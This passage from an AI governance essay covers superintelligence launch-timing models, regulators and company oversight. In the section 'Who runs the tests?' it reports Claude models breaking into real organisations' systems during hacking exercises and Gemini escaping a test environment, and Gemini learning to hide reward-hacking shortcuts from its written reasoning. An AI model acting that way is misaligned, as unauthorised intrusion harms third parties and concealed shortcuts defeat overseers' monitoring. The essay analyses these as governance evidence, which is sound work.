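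He also argues that alignment research can make matters worse by bringing superintelligence sooner. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano began developing it in the mid-2010s as safety research. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and the method made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history. ChatGPT's success then helped start an expensive race towards superintelligence. Companies pay for this kind of safety because their customers want well-behaved products, but no customer pays them to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so that work gets far less money.

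This means that an AI system could pass every test of its behaviour and still arrive too soon, if society lacked the means to survive whatever the system made possible.

The claim about speed is the weaker half of the objection. Feedback training helped make chatbots popular, but companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models polite and might soon have found another way. Nielsen does not estimate how much time the method saved. One example can't show that alignment research in general speeds AI up more than it protects people, especially since some of it, such as searching for hidden loyalties, does little to make a product more attractive.

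The best reply to the rest of the objection is that only aligned superintelligence could offer lasting protection. Screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences and policing laboratories would help for a while, but would eventually fail against attackers with ever better AI. An aligned superintelligence could look for recipes for ruin before anyone else found them, prepare defences and refuse to develop technologies that society can't yet handle. Some human scientists have shown this kind of foresight by publicly abandoning work towards mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones, when they realised that immune systems might not recognise such organisms. A superintelligence should be better than they were at predicting which research is dangerous.

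This reply makes a good case that alignment is necessary, but the protection works only if the careful systems stay ahead of the careless ones and the owners of the most powerful systems cooperate. Nielsen answers that several parties will build superintelligence, and some of their intentions will conflict, unless one organisation achieves totalitarian dominance. Preventing that conflict takes agreements and bodies able to enforce them. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength. An Olympic hopeful probably needs it, but it isn't enough to win a medal, and it may even get in the way if the swimmer trains nothing else. On what to do instead, he writes "I wish I knew", though he favours work that builds governance and defences outside the AI companies.

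### Who runs the tests?

Even a rule based only on technical safety would need people to run the tests, interpret the results and stop when the results were bad. Two mistakes that AI companies reported in 2026 show how much depends on those people.

In September, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about exercises in which its Claude models were supposed to hack fictional targets. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in environments built by an outside testing partner had left them connected, and on four occasions they broke into real organisations' systems. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. The tests Anthropic ran before release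 had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

The company then had trouble establishing what had happened. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. Staff found the fourth in August, when they were gathering transcripts for METR's independent investigation and realised that the first search had missed a whole set of them. Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July, it had called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that what the models wrote did not justify such strong claims about what they believed. Its more careful analysis found that they had tended to disregard good evidence that their targets were real.

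Better organisation would have prevented the break-ins, but it would not have made the models less reckless. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a separate test, and the model again took unauthorised actions. The misconfiguration behind the break-ins exposed a weakness that competent testing had missed, because Anthropic had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, reported that a testing partner's misconfiguration also caused Google's incident.

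Google's other mistake affected the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers rely on this reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them. Google knew this and tried to avoid it, but Dragan and Popa (2026) explained in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the penalty reached the written reasoning by accident in one small training run.

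Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

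Anyone who saw only the 61% fall would have thought the model was becoming more honest. To interpret the figure correctly, they would have needed to know that the grader could see the model's reasoning during training, which an outside inspector might never learn. The run was not part of any product, and Google found the error and published it. But a less competent or less candid developer could make the same mistake on a more important model and present the result as good news.

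Both cases concern the competence of the organisations that build and test AI. They are good evidence that technical safety depends on the quality of those organisations, but very weak evidence on whether a police force or a parliament must improve before developers go ahead. A defender of the technical view could accept this link between safety and competence, and add to the standard a requirement that developers prove their testing was sound as well as that their model had passed.

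Acting on a bad result takes independence as well as competence. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling superintelligence and admitted that its existing methods would not be enough. Ten months later, it disbanded the team after a wave of resignations, and the team's leader, Jan Leike, said that the company had cut corners on safety and given the team too few resources. MIRI uses this history to argue that even a well-funded emergency programme to solve alignment would fail, and it calls the obstacle "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". The programme's leaders would have to be able to recognise a fatal flaw in a proposal and be free to reject every proposal they received, while the people around them would have strong incentives to oversell their own. The neutral certifier that Carlsmith proposes would need much the same qualities,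 and enough access to find mistakes like Google's.

### When technical safety would be enough

MIRI's argument would make the builder's character irrelevant only if the chance of losing control were very high for every possible builder, and no builder could be good enough to lower it much. Other institutions would still matter, because somebody would have to enforce the worldwide ban without abusing the powers it gave them, and decide when scientists had reached a real consensus that it was safe to continue. Those bodies would need to be competent and accountable for as long as the ban lasted, which MIRI thinks could be several generations of researchers.

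The hopeful view depends on more things going right. Tests would have to give the correct answer no matter who ran them, and safeguards would have to be impossible to strip out of a copy. Aligned AI would have to help before anyone made an irreversible decision, and defences would have to keep up with new weapons. The people in control would also have to want better institutions, or the AI would have to refuse to help them make institutions worse.

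Intent alignment can't make a system refuse a bad operator. A purely technical solution would have to go further and produce a system that reliably serves good operators and resists bad ones. Law-following AI is a partial attempt at this, but the legislature sets the standard it follows. Someone would have to write any other standard too, and if that were a company with nobody to check it, the system would be only as trustworthy as the company.

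## How is the best pace calculated, and where do institutions enter?

Someone who accepts that technical safety and institutions both matter still has to decide how long to wait for them to improve. During the wait, people go on dying of diseases that better AI might cure, and nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible. Philosophers and economists have built models that weigh the harm of waiting against the danger it removes. Few of these models account for who will control the AI. Adding this is fairly easy, but the result complicates the view that AI should slow down whenever institutions get worse.

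### Risk that builds up and risk taken once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it builds up over time. Nuclear war is a state risk, since fifty years with nuclear weapons are more dangerous than five. Step risk comes from making a change, and people take it once, however long they waited beforehand. The chance that a newly launched superintelligence kills everyone is a step risk.

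In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to surgery for severe heart disease. Every day without treatment carries a small chance of a fatal heart attack, and these chances add up, while the operation carries a much larger chance of death all at once. Whether to operate today depends on how dangerous the operation is now and how quickly the surgeons are improving.

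Modelers usually express state risk as a hazard rate, the chance that a bad event happens in a given month or year if it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1% a month gives a probability of about 11% over a year.

AI development involves both state risk and step risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) models the state risk as the chance that an AI system already in use escapes control in any given month, and the step risk as the added danger of training a stronger one. Slowing down spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Delay therefore increases the total risk unless people use the time to make something safer.

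Bad institutions can also cause both kinds of risk. The chance that a president seizes power in the week a new system arrives is a step risk. A police force that will own the system for decades creates a state risk, because it could come under a worse minister in any of those years.

### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts years of life for people alive today. He assumes the average person would live 40 more years without superintelligence, which he represents as a constant risk of death of *m*₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, a year. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. That risk, *m*₁, is about 1/1400 a year, so people would live another 1,400 years on average.

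If the only choice were between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching would raise life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%. A 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already have. If survivors could expect only 60 years, the chance of killing everyone would have to be below 33%.

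People could also launch later, after safety research has reduced the danger. Let *p*₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and let that chance fall at a steady rate *r*, so that after *t* years it is *p*(*t*) = *p*₀·exp(−*rt*). The expected years of life from launching at time *t* are

*E*(*t*) = [1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)]/*m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*)·[1 − *p*(*t*)]/*m*₁

The first term is the time an average person lives before the launch. In the second term, exp(−*m*₀*t*) is the chance of being alive at the launch, 1 − *p*(*t*) is the chance that the launch goes well, and 1/*m*₁ is the 1,400 years of life that follow.

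The best date is where *E*(*t*) stops rising. Differentiating, setting the result to zero and cancelling the common factors gives

*m*₁ − *m*₀(1 − *p*) + *rp* = 0

The middle term is the cost of delay, which comes from people who die while waiting and would have survived the launch. The last term, *rp*, is the fall in launch risk. The tiny *m*₁ term is there because people also live through the year of waiting. Solving for *p* shows that the right moment comes when launch risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), and the time it takes to get there is

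*t*\* = (1/*r*)·ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now.

Suppose a launch today would carry a 20% risk, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Then *r* = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, and the risk at which to launch is 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6%. Risk falls from 20% to 18.6% in 0.67 years, about eight months. The table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives 8.1 months. (One cell elsewhere in that table looks like a copying error. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it has 14.3 years, the same as its neighbour, but the formula gives 31.4.)

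Those eight months raise life expectancy only slightly, from 1,120 years to about 1,120.8, and people then accept an 18.6% chance of extinction. Under Bostrom's formula, the wait ends at such a high risk because 2.5% of the population dies in each further year and loses a chance at 1,400 years of life.

As safety progress gets faster, the best wait before launch first lengthens and then shortens. With the same 20% starting risk, it is best to launch at once if risk falls by 1% a year, because waiting achieves so little. If risk falls by 50% a year, the best wait is 2.6 years. At 99% a year, it is under ten months, because most of the risk is soon gone.

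The best wait also depends on people's preferences. In the eight-month case, it grows to 2.6 years if people value each year 3% less than the year before it, because the distant centuries count for less. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to zero. If people also get somewhat less value from each additional year of life, it rises to 1.1 years.

Bostrom thinks safety would improve fastest in the first weeks or months after researchers had the finished system to study, and more slowly afterwards. In many of his more detailed scenarios, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

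Bostrom's plan depends most on institutions during the pause. A small number of people then have a system far more powerful than anyone else's, which is where Forethought's coup scenarios start. Those people could misuse the system without releasing it. Bostrom adds that safety tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their plans based on the results, and his equations assume that they are.

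### Adding institutions to the model

In Bostrom's model, *p* is the chance that AI kills everyone, and no variable represents the quality of the people or organisations in charge. Neither Bostrom nor any other author named here has proposed the extension that follows, which uses invented numbers to show how its parts fit together.

Let *p* be the sum of technical risk and institutional risk. Technical risk is the chance that the launched system escapes control with disastrous results. Institutional risk is the chance that the system obeys and its operators use it to seize power or do something equally disastrous. Suppose for now that either kind of disaster is as bad as extinction.

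Institutional risk may rise as well as fall, so the steady decline in Bostrom's formula no longer fits. The condition behind it still works. Waiting a little longer pays as long as total risk is falling, each year, by more than

*m*₀(1 − *p*) − *m*₁

When *p* is 20%, this comes to 0.025 × 0.8 − 0.0007, or about 1.9 percentage points a year. Delay has to reduce risk by at least that much to make up for the people who die in the meantime.

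Suppose the 20% consists of 15 points of technical risk and 5 points of institutional risk, and safety research lowers technical risk by 3 points a year. If institutions stay as they are, total risk also falls by 3 points a year, and it is better to wait. If institutional risk rises by 1.5 points a year because courts and legislatures are losing their power to check the government, total risk falls by only 1.5 points a year. That is less than 1.9, so it is better to launch now.

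The starting quality of institutions matters much less than its trend. If institutional risk started at 25% instead of 5%, total risk would be 40%, and the required fall would be 1.4 points a year instead of 1.9. Because *m*₀ is 1/40, a difference of one point a year in the trend matters as much as a difference of 40 points in the level.

In the extended model, a country should wait if its institutions are poor but improving, and hurry if they are good but decaying, so that the launch happens while its courts still work. A simple conditional pace would do the opposite, slowing AI down as institutions got worse.

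That conclusion may not hold, though, because the test covers only the near future and a bad trend may not last. Suppose institutional risk rises by 1.5 points a year for two years under a bad government and then falls by 1.5 points a year under its successor, while technical risk falls by three points a year throughout. Launching today gives 1,120 expected years of life. Launching after two years gives about 1,107, but launching after four gives about 1,169. The country should therefore wait for the successor to reduce the risk, even though waiting fails the one-year test.

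Friederich warned that obedient systems stay dangerous for as long as they exist, but the case for hurrying also assumes that all the institutional risk comes at launch. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year after launch that somebody uses the system to kill everyone. Life expectancy after a successful launch then drops from 1,400 years to about 93, so people lose much less by waiting. To justify the wait, risk has to fall by only 0.9 percentage points a year instead of 1.9, and waiting is worthwhile even while institutions decay. Launching early to avoid bad rulers makes sense only if the launch keeps them away from the system afterwards.

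Finally, in the example, the pace of AI development doesn't affect how fast institutions decline. If AI systems already in use are causing part of that decline, slower development might slow it too.

### How bad is a power grab?

Most people would probably survive a power grab, so it may be wrong to count it as equal to extinction. Let *w* be the badness of a power grab as a fraction of the badness of extinction. The calculation then multiplies institutional risk by *w*.

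With *w* at one half, the country with decaying institutions should wait after all. The 1.5-point yearly rise in institutional risk counts as only 0.75, so weighted risk falls by 2.25 points a year, which is more than the fall of about 2.0 needed to justify waiting. The answer changes when *w* is about 0.69, so people who think tyranny is nearly as bad as extinction should favor launching before the courts weaken further over giving safety researchers more time.

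But a low weight doesn't always favour waiting. Suppose technical risk falls by one point a year and institutional risk by 1.5. At full weight the total falls by 2.5 points, which justifies waiting. At half weight it falls by only 1.75, so launching is better. Lowering *w* reduces the effect of institutions whether they are improving or getting worse. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction would set *w* above 1, and the trend in institutions could then outweigh the effect of a good deal of safety research.

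Under Bostrom's way of counting, *w* depends on what the new rulers do with the medicine. If they keep it to themselves, everyone else still has 40 years instead of 1,400 and loses 97% of what a good launch would have given them, so *w* is about 0.97. If the rulers share it, *w* is zero, because a measure that counts only years of life ignores lost freedom. Bostrom's 1,400-year figure therefore depends partly on an assumption about institutions, that whoever controls superintelligence will let everyone benefit.

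### Whose future counts?

A person's chance of dying in the next year is much larger than the chance that civilisation collapses, so the answer depends heavily on which of them matters. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. If the aim is for civilisation to reach a safe future, and superintelligence would remove those other dangers, then *m*₀ is 0.001 and *m*₁ is zero. At a launch risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile as long as that risk falls by more than 0.08 percentage points a year.

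Bostrom credits this version of the test to a 2021 model by Binder. Under Binder's rule, people should launch once the proportional rate at which safety is improving has dropped to the background hazard. Until then, each year of waiting improves the chance that civilisation survives.

Carlsmith also thinks Bostrom's 2.5% is too high for individuals, though he says he hasn't fully traced the difference between their estimates. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75%. A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right average for the years people have left, but most deaths come in old age, so far fewer than 2.5% of people would die during a one-year delay. Carlsmith's figure is therefore better for short delays.

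The difference is large. The table shows the result of each figure when launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year.

| What is at stake | Yearly background risk | Fall in launch risk needed to justify waiting, at 20% | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today, using Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | 1.9 points a year | 8 months |
| People alive today, using Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | 0.5 points a year | 11 years |
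| Civilisation, using Carlsmith's figure | 0.1% | 0.08 points a year | 29 years |

The 11-year figure is somewhat too high, because people now alive will be older by then and more of them will die each year. Still, correcting one input lengthens the delay from months to years, even with no weight given to future generations.

Carlsmith's own conclusion is more modest than 29 years. He thinks delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year. He expects that reduction to be easy to achieve for several years, but perhaps not for decades. He also warns that the background risk could rise during the delay, for instance if weaker AI helped more people make biological weapons.

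These lower thresholds also give people who care about future generations good reason to wait for technical safety even while institutions are getting worse, unless institutional risk rises nearly as fast as technical risk falls. In the earlier example, technical risk fell by three points a year. Institutional risk would have to rise by about 2.5 points a year to justify an early launch using Carlsmith's figure for individuals, and by 2.9 points using his figure for civilisation.

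In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the numbers and also finds it striking that Bostrom considers only people alive today, since much of Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number who might live later. Bostrom says openly that he is leaving future generations for another paper. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom publish calculations that favour a rapid launch without defending them as advice.

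Häggström also complains that most of the analysis reduces what people want to their own well-being. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but his guess is reasonable. Bostrom does allow for the declining value of extra years, but far too mildly to lead someone to refuse that gamble.

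Häggström's remaining objection is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population, because requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban. A calculation of expected life-years leaves consent out, so it could favor a launch that is good for people on average even if a few executives had no right to make that decision for them. Meeting Häggström's demand would require institutions that could ask billions of people and make developers respect the answer.

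Even under Bostrom's method, the best launch date depends on who is choosing. He notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to wait another few decades, they may keep postponing the launch, and he thinks this is more likely if one dominant organisation controls the decision.

Bostrom cautions that nobody can directly set the date of superintelligence, and that trying to reach the ideal date could produce a worse one. He lists many ways a pause could backfire, several of which involve the institutions that would run it. He concludes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". That is correct, because a model without institutions can't show what real institutions should do, though Häggström would also call it more deniability.

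### What economists assume about the people in charge

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction for each year of use. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. In the United States, it is now worth about six times.

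How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly people lose interest in additional wealth. If they lose interest slowly (logarithmic utility), the AI should run for 40 years, which would make consumption 55 times higher but carry a one-in-three chance of human extinction. If they lose interest faster, so that no amount of wealth could raise their well-being past a fixed ceiling, the AI runs for 4.5 years in Jones's central case, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio is only five, which is below the starting value of six, so nobody should turn the AI on.

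Jones's results help explain why so much danger is acceptable in Bostrom's model. In a second model, Jones treats extinction as a one-off risk. With the more cautious preferences, society should accept a risk of up to about 5% for faster growth alone, but up to 29% if AI also halves the death rate. The limit is higher in the second case because extra years of life offset a risk of death directly, while extra consumption soon adds little value. In Bostrom's basic model, all of the benefit comes as extra years of life.

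Jones admits that he leaves out spending on AI safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. He also leaves out institutions. Instead, a single planner who wants the greatest total welfare decides how much AI to use.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper on existential risk and growth reaches a more optimistic conclusion about speed. As Bostrom summarises it, humanity may be living through a "time of perils", when people can already make things that could wipe them out but can't yet afford much protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the long-run chance of survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous. This works only if a richer society spends more on safety. If its government spends the money on weapons, or its companies spend it racing each other, growth may bring the danger sooner without increasing protection against it.

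*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models firms that have the wrong incentives. A new technology raises growth in every industry but may turn out to have very harmful uses, and an industry that has adopted it may be unable to stop using it. Society learns about the danger over time. In the paper's example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8%, and more industries can safely adopt the technology.

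In this example, half of the industries that have adopted the technology can't abandon it after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's gross output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and nearly 60 years if it adds 1.8 points. A better technology should be adopted more slowly because its misuse does more damage. Firms adopt it too early because they bear only part of that damage.

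Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with taxes that vary by industry, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until people know more. Both remedies need a government that knows roughly where the dangers are and wants to prevent them, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume such a government exists. In one sentence of their conclusion, they mention that faster adoption could become the best choice if regulation can prevent misuse. The best pace would then depend on regulation, but they leave this for future work.

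The result also depends on whether people can learn about harms by waiting. Gans (2024), one of a group of economists who study learning by use, asks how fast society should adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. If people discover harms mainly by using a technology, slow adoption delays the discovery. Gans also describes a drawback of unpredictable rules. Patents on medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law might be extended.

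Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine both ways of learning. They study a developer whose interests differ from society's and who may know more than the regulator. The regulator best protects against the worst case by capping how far the developer can scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The developer can always go more slowly than the cap allows. Under their assumptions, the regulator never has a reason to abandon this policy partway, which is not true of other policies that protect equally well.

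The model comes closest to including institutions in an extension that covers the use of time to reduce harm, for example through safety research, vaccines, or economic policies and legal rules that take time to put in place. A dangerous technology can become safe at some rate, which may be lower once the technology is in use on a large scale. That gives a reason to go slowly while institutions catch up. But the change goes only from dangerous to safe, so the model leaves out the possibility that institutions get worse during the delay. It also assumes throughout that the regulator shares society's interests, so it leaves out the risk that a regulator with other interests sets the pace.

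Gan's regulator promises to limit the monthly risk of catastrophe. It also promises to limit how far development falls behind schedule, because a rival could catch up. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. In Gan's main scenario, a company takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. The final system would be 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, gaining that knowledge would take about 17 months.

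The schedule allows a delay of up to 12 months, so the company has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can keep both promises. If it is moderately more productive than that minimum, the company can do safety research first and then repeat its original development path with a smaller share of its computers, because its computing power would have grown in the meantime. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% at full speed to 8%, and customers would lose 13% of the value of the company's services over five years. The 75% comes from an illustration by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these are results for a scenario, not forecasts.

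Gan's model counts only a loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, not a power grab by the company or the government. It also assumes that the regulator can enforce its rules. But the method could be useful for institutions, because it shows what a regulator would have to know before promising anything. A government that delayed AI until its courts or regulators were ready would need to estimate how much each year of delay lowers the chance of abuse. If the reduction were too small, or negative, the government could not promise both better institutions and a delay short enough to keep its lead.

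## Can today's regulators and AI companies govern what they deploy?

In Gan's model, the regulator can enforce its rules, but real regulators are weaker. In November 2026, the American government centre that assesses the safety of new AI models had $10 million a year and no permanent head. Technology policy researchers have two explanations for why public bodies so often fall behind.

### Why regulators tend to act late

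While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't predict what it will do to society. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that the effects become evident only once people have turned the technology into products, spread them widely and built social and economic life around them. By then, so much depends on the technology that it is hard to change. Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this the "dilemma of control", now usually known as the Collingridge dilemma.

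Recent AI cases fit both halves of the dilemma. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but the MP Anneliese Dodds told ministers in 2026 that this work had not prevented the chatbot Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, according to a transcript on Westminster Brief. Testers can find out whether a model will make such images, but predicting how many people will ask for them is much harder. The Chinese company Z.ai released its model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone could download copies that could not later be recalled. The American centre published its assessment after the release, according to its parent agency, NIST.

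These cases illustrate the dilemma but can't show how common it is, since people rarely write about technologies that regulators corrected without trouble. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) also questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and power. The assumption about timing fits AI poorly, because companies replace their models every few months, giving regulators a new chance to intervene each time. Collingridge wanted people to keep technologies controllable so that they could correct their mistakes, rather than try to get better at prediction.

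The other explanation is the pacing problem, which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described to ASU News in *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as technology outpacing governance and regulation. Technology Liberation Front's *Three short responses to the pacing problem* (2018) quotes Larry Downes, who says that technology changes exponentially while legal systems change incrementally. Marchant also sees a mismatch in scope, because regulators traditionally assess whether a product is safe and effective, while new technologies also raise questions about privacy and autonomy.

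The European Union's AI Act is good evidence for the pacing problem. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models partway through the negotiations. The main duties for high-risk systems will start in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

A common remedy for the pacing problem is to write laws that don't mention any particular technology. Bennett Moses, a legal scholar at the University of New South Wales, found that such drafting may work for existing technologies but fails as technology changes. Bennett Moses would look beyond the wording of laws to the institutions around them. If that is right, a legislature can't solve the problem by passing one very good law and leaving it alone.

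### Europe's postponed rules

Under the AI Act, high-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring, education and biometric identification. Their makers have to manage risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the systems. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the first deadline, and postponed the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

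The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, citing late technical standards, which tell companies in detail how to comply, and missing official guidance. Some member states also had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the act or the bodies that would certify products. The Commission argued that starting on time would therefore make compliance much more expensive. Industry pressure may also have played a part, since dozens of large European companies had asked for a two-year pause that July.

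Technology moving faster than the law only partly explains this delay. The rules had been law for two years, but the EU and its members lacked the governance capacity to apply them.

Under a conditional pace, companies would have had to wait until the authorities were ready before selling high-risk systems. The EU instead postponed the rules, and companies can sell these systems in the meantime. The Commission had proposed a condition for starting the rules, rather than for selling the systems. The duties would have started a set time after it confirmed that standards and guidance were available, and no later than the two new dates. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around but mean the duties will start even if the standards aren't ready.

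### What the public bodies have

Britain has the best-equipped government institute for testing AI. The country's science department, DSIT (2026), reports that the AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, has tested over 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. A minister told the House of Lords in June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

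The UK's AI Security Institute depends on companies' cooperation, which is why Anthropic could decide not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1. Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that a minister was asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, and replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software better than a model that a company uses internally to build its next one. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. If it pressed companies too hard, it could lose the access that makes it useful.

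The American counterpart began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of the leading AI companies are American, but the center's budget is about an eighth of the British institute's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News. In April, the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months.

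Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the White House could soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen, which would make the centre more competent but less independent.

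The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why the centre's reports on how safely certain systems performed had stopped. The halt was not complete, since NIST lists recent work on incident response and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks. The draft is open for comment until February 2027.

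The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the centre had about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. It estimates that the centre would need $26 million a year to run basic tests and $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan. If the United States spent the same share of its government budget on this work as Britain does, the centre would get $850 million.

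The $84 million estimate comes from an advocate, but members of Congress also think the centre needs more money. A House committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year, less than even the minimal version would cost. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

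In June, President Trump signed an order giving the government an earlier look at frontier models. A draft allowed 90 days for the review, but the final version allowed 30 after opposition from industry, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Trump had cancelled an earlier signing because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger America's lead, Fortune (2026) reported. The centre has so few staff that it might not finish a thorough review in 30 days, and because companies take part voluntarily, one in a hurry has little reason to offer more time.

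The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself and restrict their sale. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission planned for about 140 staff when it set up the office in 2024, but some of them promote AI research and industry instead of enforcing the AI Act. Because the powers are new, there is little evidence yet of how the office will use them against a large company that refuses to cooperate.

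None of the three bodies combines strong technical expertise, legal power and influence over companies in its own country. The British institute could probably tell whether a frontier model was dangerous, but it couldn't stop the model's release. The AI Office could restrict sales in Europe, but it has less control over how an American company uses a model internally.

### Who can remove the people in charge?

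At an ordinary company, shareholders can replace directors who perform badly. The two best-known AI companies have weakened that check, partly to keep investors from putting profit before safety. These companies need another way to hold their leaders to account.

Anthropic's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold company stock, so they don't gain from a higher share price. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share that a company holds for them, which leaves public shareholders with almost no say. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would keep that vote after doing so. Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

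The trust could therefore elect directors willing to dismiss a reckless chief executive. This makes it a real check, and it is better placed than investors to support a delay that costs money. But nobody outside the company elects the trustees, and the trust's powers can be amended. Customers, the public and people harmed by an Anthropic model have no vote, so they have to rely on courts and regulators.

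OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now controls a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated mission as well as returns to investors. At the time, the foundation owned about 26% of the corporation and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. However, nearly all the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation's directors are mostly overseeing their own decisions.

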